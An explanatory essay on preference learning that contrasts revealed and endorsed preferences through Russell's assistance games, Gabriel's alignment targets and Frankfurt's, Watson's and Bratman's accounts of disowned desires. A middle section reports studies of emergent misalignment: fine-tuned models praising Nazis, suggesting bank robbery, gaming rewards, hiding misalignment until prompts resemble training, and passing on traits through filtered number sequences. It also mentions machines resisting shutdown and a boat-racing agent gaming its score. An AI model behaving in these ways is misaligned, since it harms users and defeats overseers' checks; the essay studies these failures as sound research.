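# Learning preferences from behaviour that people disown, and modelling what individuals and groups prefer

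## What preference-learning systems learn from

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses what people choose, rate or say to estimate what they want. Engineers use it to pick the next video in a feed and to shape how a chatbot answers, and researchers hope to use it for household robots and personal assistants. All preference-learning methods start from human behaviour, but people often behave in ways they would rather not.

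Suppose that every year a man means to file his tax return in March, but files after the deadline, pays the late fee and calls himself a fool. He then hands the job to a software assistant that holds ten years of his records. Whether the assistant should also file late is a separate question from what it should conclude he wants. It might file on time because its makers programmed it to, but still record him as someone who likes filing late, which would make it a poor guide to the next deadline he asks for help with.

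### Preferences and utility

Here, a preference is a person's ranking of one outcome over another, all things considered. On any given evening, a man may find television more pleasant than tax forms, but that ranks them only by pleasantness. All things considered, he may still prefer a finished return to an evening off.

Economists and computer scientists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to preferred outcomes. A gamble's number is its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose filing in March gets 10, filing on the last night gets 6 and missing the deadline gets 0. A plan with even odds of filing in March or missing the deadline then scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so a man with this utility function would prefer filing on the last night, which scores 6. The mathematician John von Neumann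 and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, whether or not they have any numbers in mind.

One of those conditions is transitivity, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes in *If We Succeed* (2022): someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Real people break this rule. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines a customer who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza the customer gets, they would prefer another. But if they prefer any of the three to going hungry, a robot can satisfy that preference by serving one of them, and leave the preferences among the three alone.

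### Revealed, stated, endorsed and disowned

A *revealed preference* is the one an observer would attribute to a person from choices alone. If a man has filed his tax return late for ten years and paid the late fee each time, an observer would infer that he prefers to file late. A *stated preference* is what the person reports when asked, and this man says he would prefer to file in March. An *endorsed preference* is one he stands by when he reflects on it. A *disowned preference* is a motive he acts on but rejects on reflection. In this case, it is whatever keeps him from filing, whether that is dread of the form or the desire to watch television.

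Stated and revealed preferences can both differ from what a person endorses. The man might say March because it sounds responsible. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes stated preferences as leaning towards ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences emerge under the constraints and trade-offs of a real situation.

Some experimental evidence favours watching people over asking them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively by making choices than by writing instructions. The paper attributes the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words, and finds it widest among people whose choices showed more of the quirks that behavioural economists study. Many participants also misjudged which method suited them and delegated to the less accurate AI. These results are a good reason not to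 rely on written instructions alone, but they don't settle the tax case, because the man there has no trouble putting his answer, "March", into words. The paper also acknowledges that when statements and choices diverge, a person's true preferences may be unclear.

Other fields have drawn similar distinctions under other names. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists several: behavioural economists separate "normative" from "behavioral" preferences, and other writers propose "laundered" preferences, with biases removed. The paper also objects that a preference ordering records that A ranks above B but not why, an objection that applies to all of these distinctions. A man who enjoys the thrill of a missed deadline and a man who dreads the form can have identical filing records, and anyone who wants to tell them apart needs a standard from outside the ordering.

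### Three ways to train on human behaviour

Imitation learning uses records of what people did in each situation to train a policy, which is a rule that maps situations to actions. Training adjusts the policy until its actions match the recorded ones. A system trained on the man's ten years of filing would file late too, but nothing in the procedure estimates why he did. The first stage of training a language model has the same form, because the network learns to predict the next word that people wrote.

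Inverse reinforcement learning takes much the same records and infers a reward function, a set of scores for outcomes that would explain the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the engineer supplies the reward function and the system finds, by trial and error, the behaviour that collects the most reward. Russell calls the two processes duals in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The inverse algorithm takes a candidate reward function, works out how someone pursuing it would act, and favours candidates that make the recorded actions likely. The Future of Life Institute illustrates Russell's version with a robot that watches a woman's morning routine. The robot should learn that coffee matters to her and make her some, without coming to want coffee for itself.

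Andrew Ng and Russell posed the inverse problem in 2000 as one of recovering a reward function from *optimal* behaviour, and that word causes trouble here. If the man's conduct was optimal, then late filing must have been the best thing he could do by his own lights, and the algorithm will return a reward function that makes it so. Researchers usually soften the assumption. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the commonest repair, Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice *c* rises with its expected utility:

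P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. The formula can therefore account for random mistakes, but it is much less able to account for someone who errs in the same direction every year, because under the formula a repeated error looks like a strong preference.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant, uses comparisons between answers. People see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Engineers use these marks to fit a reward model, a function that predicts how strongly people will prefer an answer and scores it accordingly. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards answers that score highly. The same exponential rule links scores to choices. With β set to 1, a rater picks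 the higher-scoring of two answers about 73 per cent of the time if their scores differ by one point, and about 95 per cent of the time if they differ by three.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class such comparisons as stated preferences, and the people who state them are often not the system's future users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that this kind of preference optimisation treats annotators' preferences as the main source of guidance, and that the guidance stays fixed after collection unless someone gathers more. The assistant has learned which answers about tax returns the annotators liked, and the man with the tax return probably appears nowhere in the data.

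Recommender systems use a cruder version of the same idea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many papers in that field model the task as showing people the items they are most likely to engage with, presuming that people find those items the most rewarding. A video feed built this way would count every hour the man spent watching videos to avoid his tax form as rewarding.

Filing dates, viewing histories and pairwise votes do not record whether people stood by their choices afterwards. A designer who wants to learn the preferences people endorse has to collect more evidence or add an assumption.

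### Russell's three principles

Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* begins from a different worry, about machines in general. In what he calls the standard model of AI, engineers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks people can almost never write their objectives down completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a wrong objective would pursue it anyway and resist attempts to switch it off. He puts forward three principles instead, as a guide for researchers and not as laws for machines to follow:

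1. The machine's only aim is to realise human preferences.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Under the first principle, the machine does not value its own survival for its own sake. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell contrasts this with Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells a robot to protect itself. He considers that law unnecessary because a machine that serves people already has a reason to keep working for as long as doing so helps them.

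The second principle makes the machine correctable. If a machine is uncertain of its objective, it can treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is about to do something unwanted, which gives it a reason to let the person switch it off. A machine that is certain of its objective has no such reason to stop when someone tells it to.

The third principle ties the word "preference" to something observable. Russell thinks it is probably meaningless to say that a preference exists if it would make no difference to any choice the person might make, actual or hypothetical. Because hypothetical choices count, what the tax man would choose if someone sat beside him with the form half filled in is evidence about him, even if nobody ever does. Russell also counts commands, requests, inaction and even the objects people make as behaviour, so the man's yearly grumbling about the fee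 counts too.

Russell can hold this principle without assuming that people's choices always reflect their preferences. He says that human imperfection comes between the two. In his example, a chess player makes a move that leads to defeat, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

The mathematical form of the proposal is the assistance game, originally called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", in which a person and a robot share one payoff. In the basic version, only the person knows the payoff function, but the robot's job is to maximise it. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible payoff functions and updates it as the two interact. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains that the main difference from plain inverse reinforcement learning is that the person knows the robot is there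 and can set out to teach it. For example, the tax man could tell his assistant to ignore the last ten years.

Russell wants the machine to learn to predict, for each person separately, which future life that person would prefer. There could be billions of these models, one for everybody on Earth. In 2019 this seemed to him a modest request, since Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. Critics often ask whose values he would put into the machine, and he answers that he does not mean to put in any moral values. As a technical term, "value" is roughly a synonym for utility and covers "anything from pizza to paradise", but he prefers the word "preferences" because it has fewer moral connotations. He also argues that a machine can learn to predict people without copying them, so one that watches an official take bribes need not learn to take them.

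Russell was still making the point years later. In *Human-Compatible AI*, an article in *Noema* magazine, Gardels prints Russell's reply that nobody he knows in the field believes in a single universal set of human values to install. But the same reply contains a judgement of the kind he wants to keep out. Russell writes that if a deeply held religious belief requires killing someone, the victim's right to life wins every time, which limits the weight that such beliefs can get. Most people would agree with this rule about which preferences count, but it did not come from a predictive model of the believer.

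### What a designer could aim at

Iason Gabriel, then at the AI company DeepMind, describes a wider range of options in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguishing six things that a system could align with. The tax return example shows how most of them differ.

| Target | What the system does | With the tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Follows "get this off my desk" to the letter, and bins the papers |
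| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | Understands that he wants the return filed |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Files late, as he always has |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Files in March |
| Interests | What is objectively good for the person | Files in March, whatever he says |
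| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Files in March and declares the cash job he left out |

Each target on Gabriel's list fixes a problem with an earlier one but has a problem of its own. Following instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as it did for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Gabriel's modern example is an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following the person's intentions avoids this problem, but it requires a good grasp of language and culture, and the person may intend something foolish or cruel.

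Revealed preferences are practical to use because the data exist, a system can respond to them in real time, and welfare economists have studied them for decades. But choices show little about situations people rarely meet, such as emergencies. Gabriel's deeper objection is that it isn't clear why revealed preferences should have any authority. People choose badly out of ignorance or addiction, or because they discount the future too steeply. Steep discounting may fully explain the man's behaviour with his tax form.

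Informed preferences remove those errors, but someone has to correct the choices people actually make, so the method no longer rests on observation alone. Many harmful preferences can also remain after correction because, as David Hume held, a fully informed and perfectly logical person can still want to hurt himself or others. Interests are better at ruling out self-harm, and people agree fairly widely that health, shelter and education are good for them, but stealing can be in someone's interest. Values can cover rights, fairness, animals and people not yet born, but someone still has to decide which values to use and who chooses them.

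Gabriel favours aligning systems with values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Such principles can combine the other targets, for example by letting people direct the system as they wish unless the result would harm somebody else. He also argues that no learning method lets designers avoid the choice of target. Someone must decide whose behaviour goes into the data and which expert to imitate, and facts about what people do cannot settle what a system ought to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would abandon preferences as a target and align each system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. On their view, the assistant should file on time because a good tax assistant does so.

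Russell's work is hard to place in a single category on Gabriel's list. Gabriel cites the original assistance-game paper under revealed preferences, which is fair for the basic version, where the person knows the payoff and behaves rationally. In *Human Compatible*, Russell expects the machine to allow for human error, which is closer to informed preferences. If a man would prefer to file his tax return in March but never has, Russell would want the machine to infer that preference from his behaviour and aim for a March filing.

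## Whether to copy the behaviour or look for the motive

People who hear that a machine will learn from human behaviour often worry that it will learn to lie, cheat and steal. A reader of *Human Compatible* raised this worry in an online discussion, *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, and did not understand why Russell expected otherwise. Russell answers in the book that a machine that studies people's motives has no more reason to copy their choices than a criminologist has to become a criminal.

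Russell's example is an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary is too small to send his children to university. Russell argues that a machine watching this man would learn that he badly wants his children to be educated and successful, rather than learning to take bribes itself, and would help him in ways that leave nobody else worse off. A reply in the online discussion similarly argues that people mostly lie and steal to get something else they want, and that a machine can learn what that is without learning to lie or steal.

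The machine's design has to separate the motive from the habit. Russell points out in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would want coffee for itself. A robot built on his first principle, whose only aim is to serve people, would have no reason to want the official's money.

An assistant that wants nothing for itself could still help the official collect the payments, by drafting his demands and keeping a list of who has paid, just as a criminologist who never breaks the law can give excellent advice to a gang. Whether it would do so depends on what else it can offer him and on whether it also gives weight to the preferences of the people who pay.

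### What the official's assistant would recommend

Suppose a university education for his children has a utility of 10 to the official, and his discomfort at the harm he does has a utility of −4. Taking a bribe to pay for the education then has a utility of 10 − 4 = 6, and refusing it has a utility of 0, so he takes it. The assistant finds a scholarship that would cover the same fees without the discomfort. If the application has a 0.7 chance of success, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is higher than the bribe's. If the chance is only 0.5, its expected utility is 5, which is lower. The two options are equal at a chance of 0.6.

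So far, the assistant has counted only what matters to the official. Suppose that the people who pay him lose 8.

| Option | Score for the official alone | Score with the victims' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the bribe, do nothing else | 0 | 0 |
| Take the bribe | 6 | −2 |
| Apply for the scholarship, 0.7 chance | 7 | 7 |
| Apply for the scholarship, 0.5 chance | 5 | 5 |

If the victims' loss is counted in full, the bribe is worse than doing nothing, but a smaller weight can also change the recommendation. When the weaker scholarship is available, any weight above one-eighth is enough, because at one-eighth the bribe is worth 6 − 8 × 1/8 = 5, the same as the scholarship. With no scholarship, the weight must exceed three-quarters before refusing is better. An assistant that correctly identifies the official's motive will therefore still recommend bribery unless it has a good enough alternative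 or gives enough weight to other people.

Getting the motive right matters too, because the official's record fits more than one. His conduct shows only that he prefers taking the bribe to refusing it. Another official might value the education at 6 and feel no discomfort. He would also score the bribe at 6, but the better scholarship would be worth only 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 to him, so he would keep taking bribes. To tell which kind of official it works for, the assistant needs evidence from a different choice, such as how he responds to a scholarship offer. Even then, it would not know whether his discomfort means he disowns taking bribes or just finds it unpleasant.

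Russell wants machines to serve everyone's preferences, and as a first approximation he weights them equally. But an assistant cannot learn that rule by watching the official. The victims' complaints are evidence of how much they lose, and someone still has to decide that the assistant should count their loss when it advises the official. Russell told Quanta Magazine that his gut feeling was that programmers could successfully give harmful preferences less weight, which leaves programmers to judge what is harmful.

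The retired reader objected that if law and ethics limit what a machine takes from people's behaviour, then behaviour is only one source among several, and Russell should not call it the "ultimate" one. That is a fair complaint about how the machine decides what to do. But Russell's third principle concerns only what people prefer, and behaviour could be the ultimate evidence of that even if the machine needs other rules for acting on those preferences.

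### Language models learn by imitation

The comparison with criminologists fits a machine that keeps its model of people separate from its own objective. Language models do not start out that way, because the first stage of their training, pretraining, is a form of imitation. If the training text includes a transcript of the official asking for a bribe, the network gets better at asking for bribes. The same network later answers users' questions, and nothing in pretraining teaches it to treat bribery only as a fact about other people.

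*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system that imitates people's writing is imitating agents with goals, so it should absorb malice and the drive for self-preservation and power along with language and reasoning. The paper considers it an open problem to make sure that such a system behaves well in every context.

Evidence that models simply copy behaviour from their training text is several years old. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found a good deal of toxic text in the web pages used for pretraining, and found that models could produce toxic language even without a prompt. Further training made this rarer, but prompts could still bring it out. Removing the toxic text before training also has a drawback. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), the models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were the worst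 at recognising it. That is a problem for an assistant that is supposed to notice when its user is extorting people.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, looked for a way to train a model that knows about toxic language but doesn't write it. They trained small language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum that they treated as almost entirely toxic. Models that saw more 4chan were better at recognising toxic language and, up to a point, also wrote more of it. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model with 10 per cent 4chan in its training text scored 49.5 for toxicity on one test, against 41.4 for a model trained only on clean text.

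The researchers then altered the models' internal activity as they wrote, pushing it away from a direction associated with toxicity. A weak push brought the 4chan model down to about 16 and the clean model only to about 36. Li and colleagues think that exposure to 4chan gave the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10 per cent of the text, and a strong push made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary writing. In these models, pretraining taught the knowledge and the habit together, and a separate step was needed to suppress the habit.

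### When one bad habit spreads

Models trained on toxic text predictably become toxic. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a small, specialised dataset. In each example, a user asked for help with programming and the assistant supplied code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

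Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither dataset made the models misbehave more widely. Betley and colleagues suggested that bad code implies malice only when it is slipped in unasked.

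If that is right, training led the model to a motive that would explain the behaviour, which is something like what Russell hopes for. But the model adopted the motive as its own, as he warned could happen, like the robot that ends up wanting coffee.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this explanation inside the models. They produced the same spread by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect.

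Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to compare the models before and after fine-tuning. The feature with the most influence over the misconduct responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models misbehave less. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to play many characters, some of them bad, and training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other vices.

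Reported rates of misaligned answers after training on bad advice vary widely. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions between 17 and 35 per cent of the time, compared with less than half a per cent after training on good advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent in a larger model trained on risky financial advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the rate exceeded 40 per cent in a small model trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

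*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and argues that models master the narrow task before they start to misbehave elsewhere. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the wider misbehaviour and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better in general. The two findings may be compatible, since a run stopped early has usually fitted its data less closely.

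Researchers also disagree about how easily the damage can be undone. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly rapid recovery but attributes most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The effect appears in enough set-ups to be taken seriously, but a percentage from one set-up is weak evidence about another model or dataset.

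### Remedies that work until the prompt changes

Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies and found that each could hide the problem without removing it. The first was to dilute the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In standard tests, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data. But when the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python code, which resembled its training, the rate rose to 25 per cent. It was still 22.3 per cent when insecure code made up only 20 per cent of the data.

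Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked better. After training on 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41 per cent of the code-formatted questions, about ten times the rate for questions without the formatting.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad conduct seem expected or acceptable. This often suppressed the misconduct in standard tests, but instructions with similar wording could bring it back, even some with the opposite meaning. The researchers also retested the control in which users asked for insecure code for a good reason. When the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1, a related OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. A legitimate reason for the behaviour therefore protects against misalignment,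 but not completely.

### Reading about a vice and practising it

In most of the fine-tuning experiments, each example had the model produce the bad answer itself, in the assistant's role. There is less evidence that reading about bad behaviour, which is mostly what a criminologist does, causes the same damage.

Vetter and colleagues came closest to testing the difference. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind the misconduct, and found many stories of villains, manipulation and domination. They cleaned up the texts, paired each with a suitable prompt and fine-tuned models on them. The most misaligned model gave misaligned answers 4.58 per cent of the time and was incoherent nearly a third of the time.

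The researchers then had a language model write new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents. Training on these raised one model's rate of misaligned answers to 10.42 per cent, with few incoherent answers. With pairs based on random documents, that model's rate was 3.96 per cent, so the villainous content contributed. The experiment can't show whether the new pairs worked because they were laid out as an assistant's answers or because a language model had phrased them.

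Training text seems to influence a model more when it describes the role that the model will later play. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on different amounts of writing about AI systems. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios in which it had to choose between a good action and a bad one. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. The figure was 51 per cent with extra documents about misbehaving AIs and 9 per cent with extra documents about well-behaved AIs.

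On scenarios that the extra documents did not cover, the bad examples made no difference, while the good ones still cut the rate from 40 to 6 per cent. After the usual later training, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs chose better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made it easier for later training to target the bad behaviour, much as Li and colleagues found with toxic language.

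In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), teaching a model that reward hacking is harmless did not stop misconduct from spreading when the model learned to do it. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a training task to get a high score without doing the work. The researchers trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find those flaws.

The risk to an assistant built on a language model therefore depends largely on how the corrupt official appears in its training data. A case study explaining why he takes bribes is unlikely to do much harm and may help the assistant recognise extortion. Thousands of examples in which the assistant writes his demands for him are far more dangerous. Russell's argument is sound for a machine with a fixed objective of serving people, but a language model starts without that objective, so its makers have to train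 it to serve people and check that it keeps doing so.

### When copying is the better choice

Some behaviour is worth copying without much thought about the motive. Drivers in Britain keep to the left because other drivers do, and a robot car that chose a side for itself would be dangerous. Skills are also often easier to show than to specify. Russell imagines the owner of a household robot explaining how to make coffee, pointing out the spare supplies and saying what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. The robot asks about the button with the steam symbol and then tries it all itself. It should copy the owner's technique without acquiring the owner's desire for coffee.

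Copying is also useful for tacit knowledge, which people can use but struggle to put into words. A baker may know by touch when dough is ready but be unable to write down a rule for it. The man who always files his tax return late may sort his receipts by a good system that he has never explained. His assistant could sensibly copy the sorting but not the late filing.

Learning even a simple skill takes some interpretation. Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot at the University of Texas that watched someone put a fork to the left of a plate. At first it could not tell whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that spot on the table, and it needed a few more demonstrations to learn the pattern.

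Pure imitation also tends to limit a machine to the skill of its teachers. The same laboratory overcame this limit by ranking demonstrations from worst to best and having the algorithm identify what became more common as they improved, so the robots could outperform the people they had learned from. A reasonable policy is to copy a method when people are happy with it, and to look for the motive when they regret what they did or when it harms someone else.

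### Finding out which one a system has learned

A designer can test a system by changing the situation so that copying and pursuing the motive lead to different actions. If someone moves the plate, a robot that has learned the custom, rather than memorised a position, moves the fork with it. If the official's children get free university places, an assistant that has learned his motive should stop recommending bribes. If it carries on, it may be copying him, or it may have inferred that he values money for its own sake. A pay rise worth as much as the bribes would help to separate these explanations, because an assistant that copies him would still recommend bribes.

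With language models, the tests should include reminders of the training data, because a model can appear safe without them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 80 per cent harmless recipes and 20 per cent poisonous fish recipes. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

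*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in quite different ways, and that a low rate could hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. The paper recommends measuring eight behaviours separately and comparing each model with one trained on harmless data of the same kind. It also tests ability separately, because a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned.

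Inspecting the training data is worthwhile but can miss problems. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed those containing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

Looking inside the network can give an earlier warning than behavioural tests. Wang and colleagues saw activity in the "toxic persona" feature rise when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while their behavioural tests showed no misalignment. Misconduct appeared in those tests at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for insecure code. They caution that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what kind of misconduct to look for.

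## Deciding which preferences a person disowns

The official's discomfort is not enough to show whether he disowns taking bribes, because people stand by some jobs they dislike and want to be rid of some habits they enjoy. Philosophers have argued since the early 1970s about what makes a desire a person's own, mostly to understand free will. Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and Michael Bratman each proposed a test that a preference-learning system could use.

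### Frankfurt: wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, while wanting not to want cigarettes is a second-order desire.

With some second-order desires, a person wants to have a desire but not to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt is more interested in what he calls second-order volitions, where a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

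Frankfurt compares three addicts who all have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain. In Frankfurt's view, he identifies with that desire and distances himself from the craving, so it makes sense for him to say that he takes the drug against his will. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", never considers which of his desires he wants to act on.

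A record of drug purchases would look the same for all three addicts. To tell them apart, a system would need evidence of the unwilling addict's attempts to quit or the willing addict's efforts to keep his habit. The wanton neither endorses nor disowns his craving, so a system with only those two labels would mislabel him. Frankfurt thinks adults can be wanton about some of their desires, and most people have probably never asked themselves whether they want to be moved by a taste for salted crisps.

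Frankfurt's test can lead to a regress. The unwilling addict might wish that he cared less about quitting, and he might have a view about that wish too. Frankfurt accepts that the series has no limit in theory, but argues that a person can end it by making a decisive commitment, which "resounds" through all the higher orders. For example, someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work doesn't need to ask whether he wants to want this.

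Watson calls this reply either lame or an admission that higher-order desires are not what matters. He argues that a second-order volition is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. If the commitment resolves the conflict, a person could commit himself directly to a course of action without forming any desires about his desires.

Frankfurt later compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it and has no reason to expect a different result can stop checking without being arbitrary. That deals fairly well with the regress, but it doesn't explain why the wish to quit should have more authority than the craving. Frankfurt also allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, so on his test a person could disown a lifelong attachment on a whim.

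### Watson: judging something worthwhile

Watson's own test, in *Free Agency* (1975), separates what moves a person from what the person values. His example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value at all in doing this, rather than seeing value in the pleasure of it that other considerations outweigh. Watson identifies a person's values with the ends and principles they would describe, in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making for a good and defensible life.

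This gives him a better answer to the question of authority. A person can reject one of their values only by relying on other values, and someone who rejected all of them would have no point of view from which to judge anything. By contrast, a person can reject any of their cravings and still have a point of view.

Watson also distinguishes disowning a desire from deciding against it. He describes two men who abstain from sex. One values sex but gives it up because he thinks a celibate life would be more fulfilling. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so he doesn't think he is giving up anything of value. Only the second man disowns the desire. Charles Taylor, in *Responsibility for Self*, similarly distinguishes setting a desire aside because it conflicts with something one wants more from rejecting it as base or unworthy.

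The corrupt official could resemble either man. If he thinks his children's education is worth his discomfort, he has weighed up the bribes and endorses taking them. If he thinks a bribe is no reason at all to sign a permit, he disowns the motive that makes him sign.

Even a disowned desire can matter to the person who has it, because leaving it unsatisfied may hurt. Watson points out that this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and that cold showers or tranquillisers might do so just as effectively as satisfying it. An assistant could take the unwilling addict's suffering seriously and still look for treatment rather than a supply of the drug.

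Two of Watson's remarks suggest difficulties in putting his test into software. He says that a desire can temporarily colour a person's judgement, so that someone with a craving sincerely calls its object worthwhile and regrets it later. The answer to "Is this worth doing?" may therefore depend on when the system asks. He also doubts that valuing is easy to define in terms of behaviour, since valuing something already involves being disposed to pursue it. As a partial check, he says that a supposed value that never inclines a person to act isn't really one of their values.

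Watson conceded in 1987 that people can wholeheartedly embrace something they do not judge best, because it is fun or thrilling. A woman might think she ought to spend her weekends on charity work but spend them riding a motorcycle instead, without regret. It would be odd to say that she disowns her preference for riding.

### Bratman: what fits a person's policies

Michael Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from three facts about adults: they reflect on their motives, make plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as lasting long enough to finish what they begin. On Bratman's account, a person endorses a desire by having a policy of treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. The policy must not conflict with the person's other policies of this kind, and the person must actually reason as it prescribes.

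Suppose a woman has decided never to let anger influence how she replies to her colleagues. She still gets angry, and occasionally she sends a furious email. But when she thinks about what to write, she doesn't treat her anger as a reason for any reply, so by Bratman's test she disowns it.

Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, describes Bratman's question as one of "agential authority", or what makes an attitude count as the agent's own. Bratman's answer is that policies have this authority because they connect what a person does now with what they did in the past and intend to do later. Hinchman puts more weight on self-trust, and on the aim of avoiding later regret at having trusted one's earlier self. This suggests that a system deciding whether a plan is still its user's own should ask again as the plan unfolds.

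Policies appeal to engineers because they often leave traces, such as a standing order to a savings account or a rule someone explained to their family. But most desires are too trivial for people to have policies about them. Policies can also outlast the reasons for them, or come from other people. A woman who has spent thirty years deferring to her husband may have a settled policy of giving her own wishes no weight. On Bratman's test, her wish to go to university would not count as hers, even though it seems more her own than the policy does.

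### Huckleberry Finn's better judgement

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner, who never did Huck any harm. His conscience torments him until he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white, he cannot do it, and says white. Afterwards he is sure he has done wrong.

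The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in 1974 to show that a person's sympathies can be better than their principles. He concluded that people should let sympathy correct their principles, though not that sympathy is always right. Nomy Arpaly goes further and thinks Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is a good reason to help him, even though Huck does not recognise it as one.

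Defenders of Frankfurt and Watson can correctly reply that the two only meant to identify which motives are a person's own, and that people can disown good motives as well as bad ones. But Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder deny that reflection determines even which motives are a person's own. In their view, a motive expresses the person to the extent that it is deeply held and fits with the rest of their character. Huck's sympathy may therefore express him better than a rule he learned from slaveholders.

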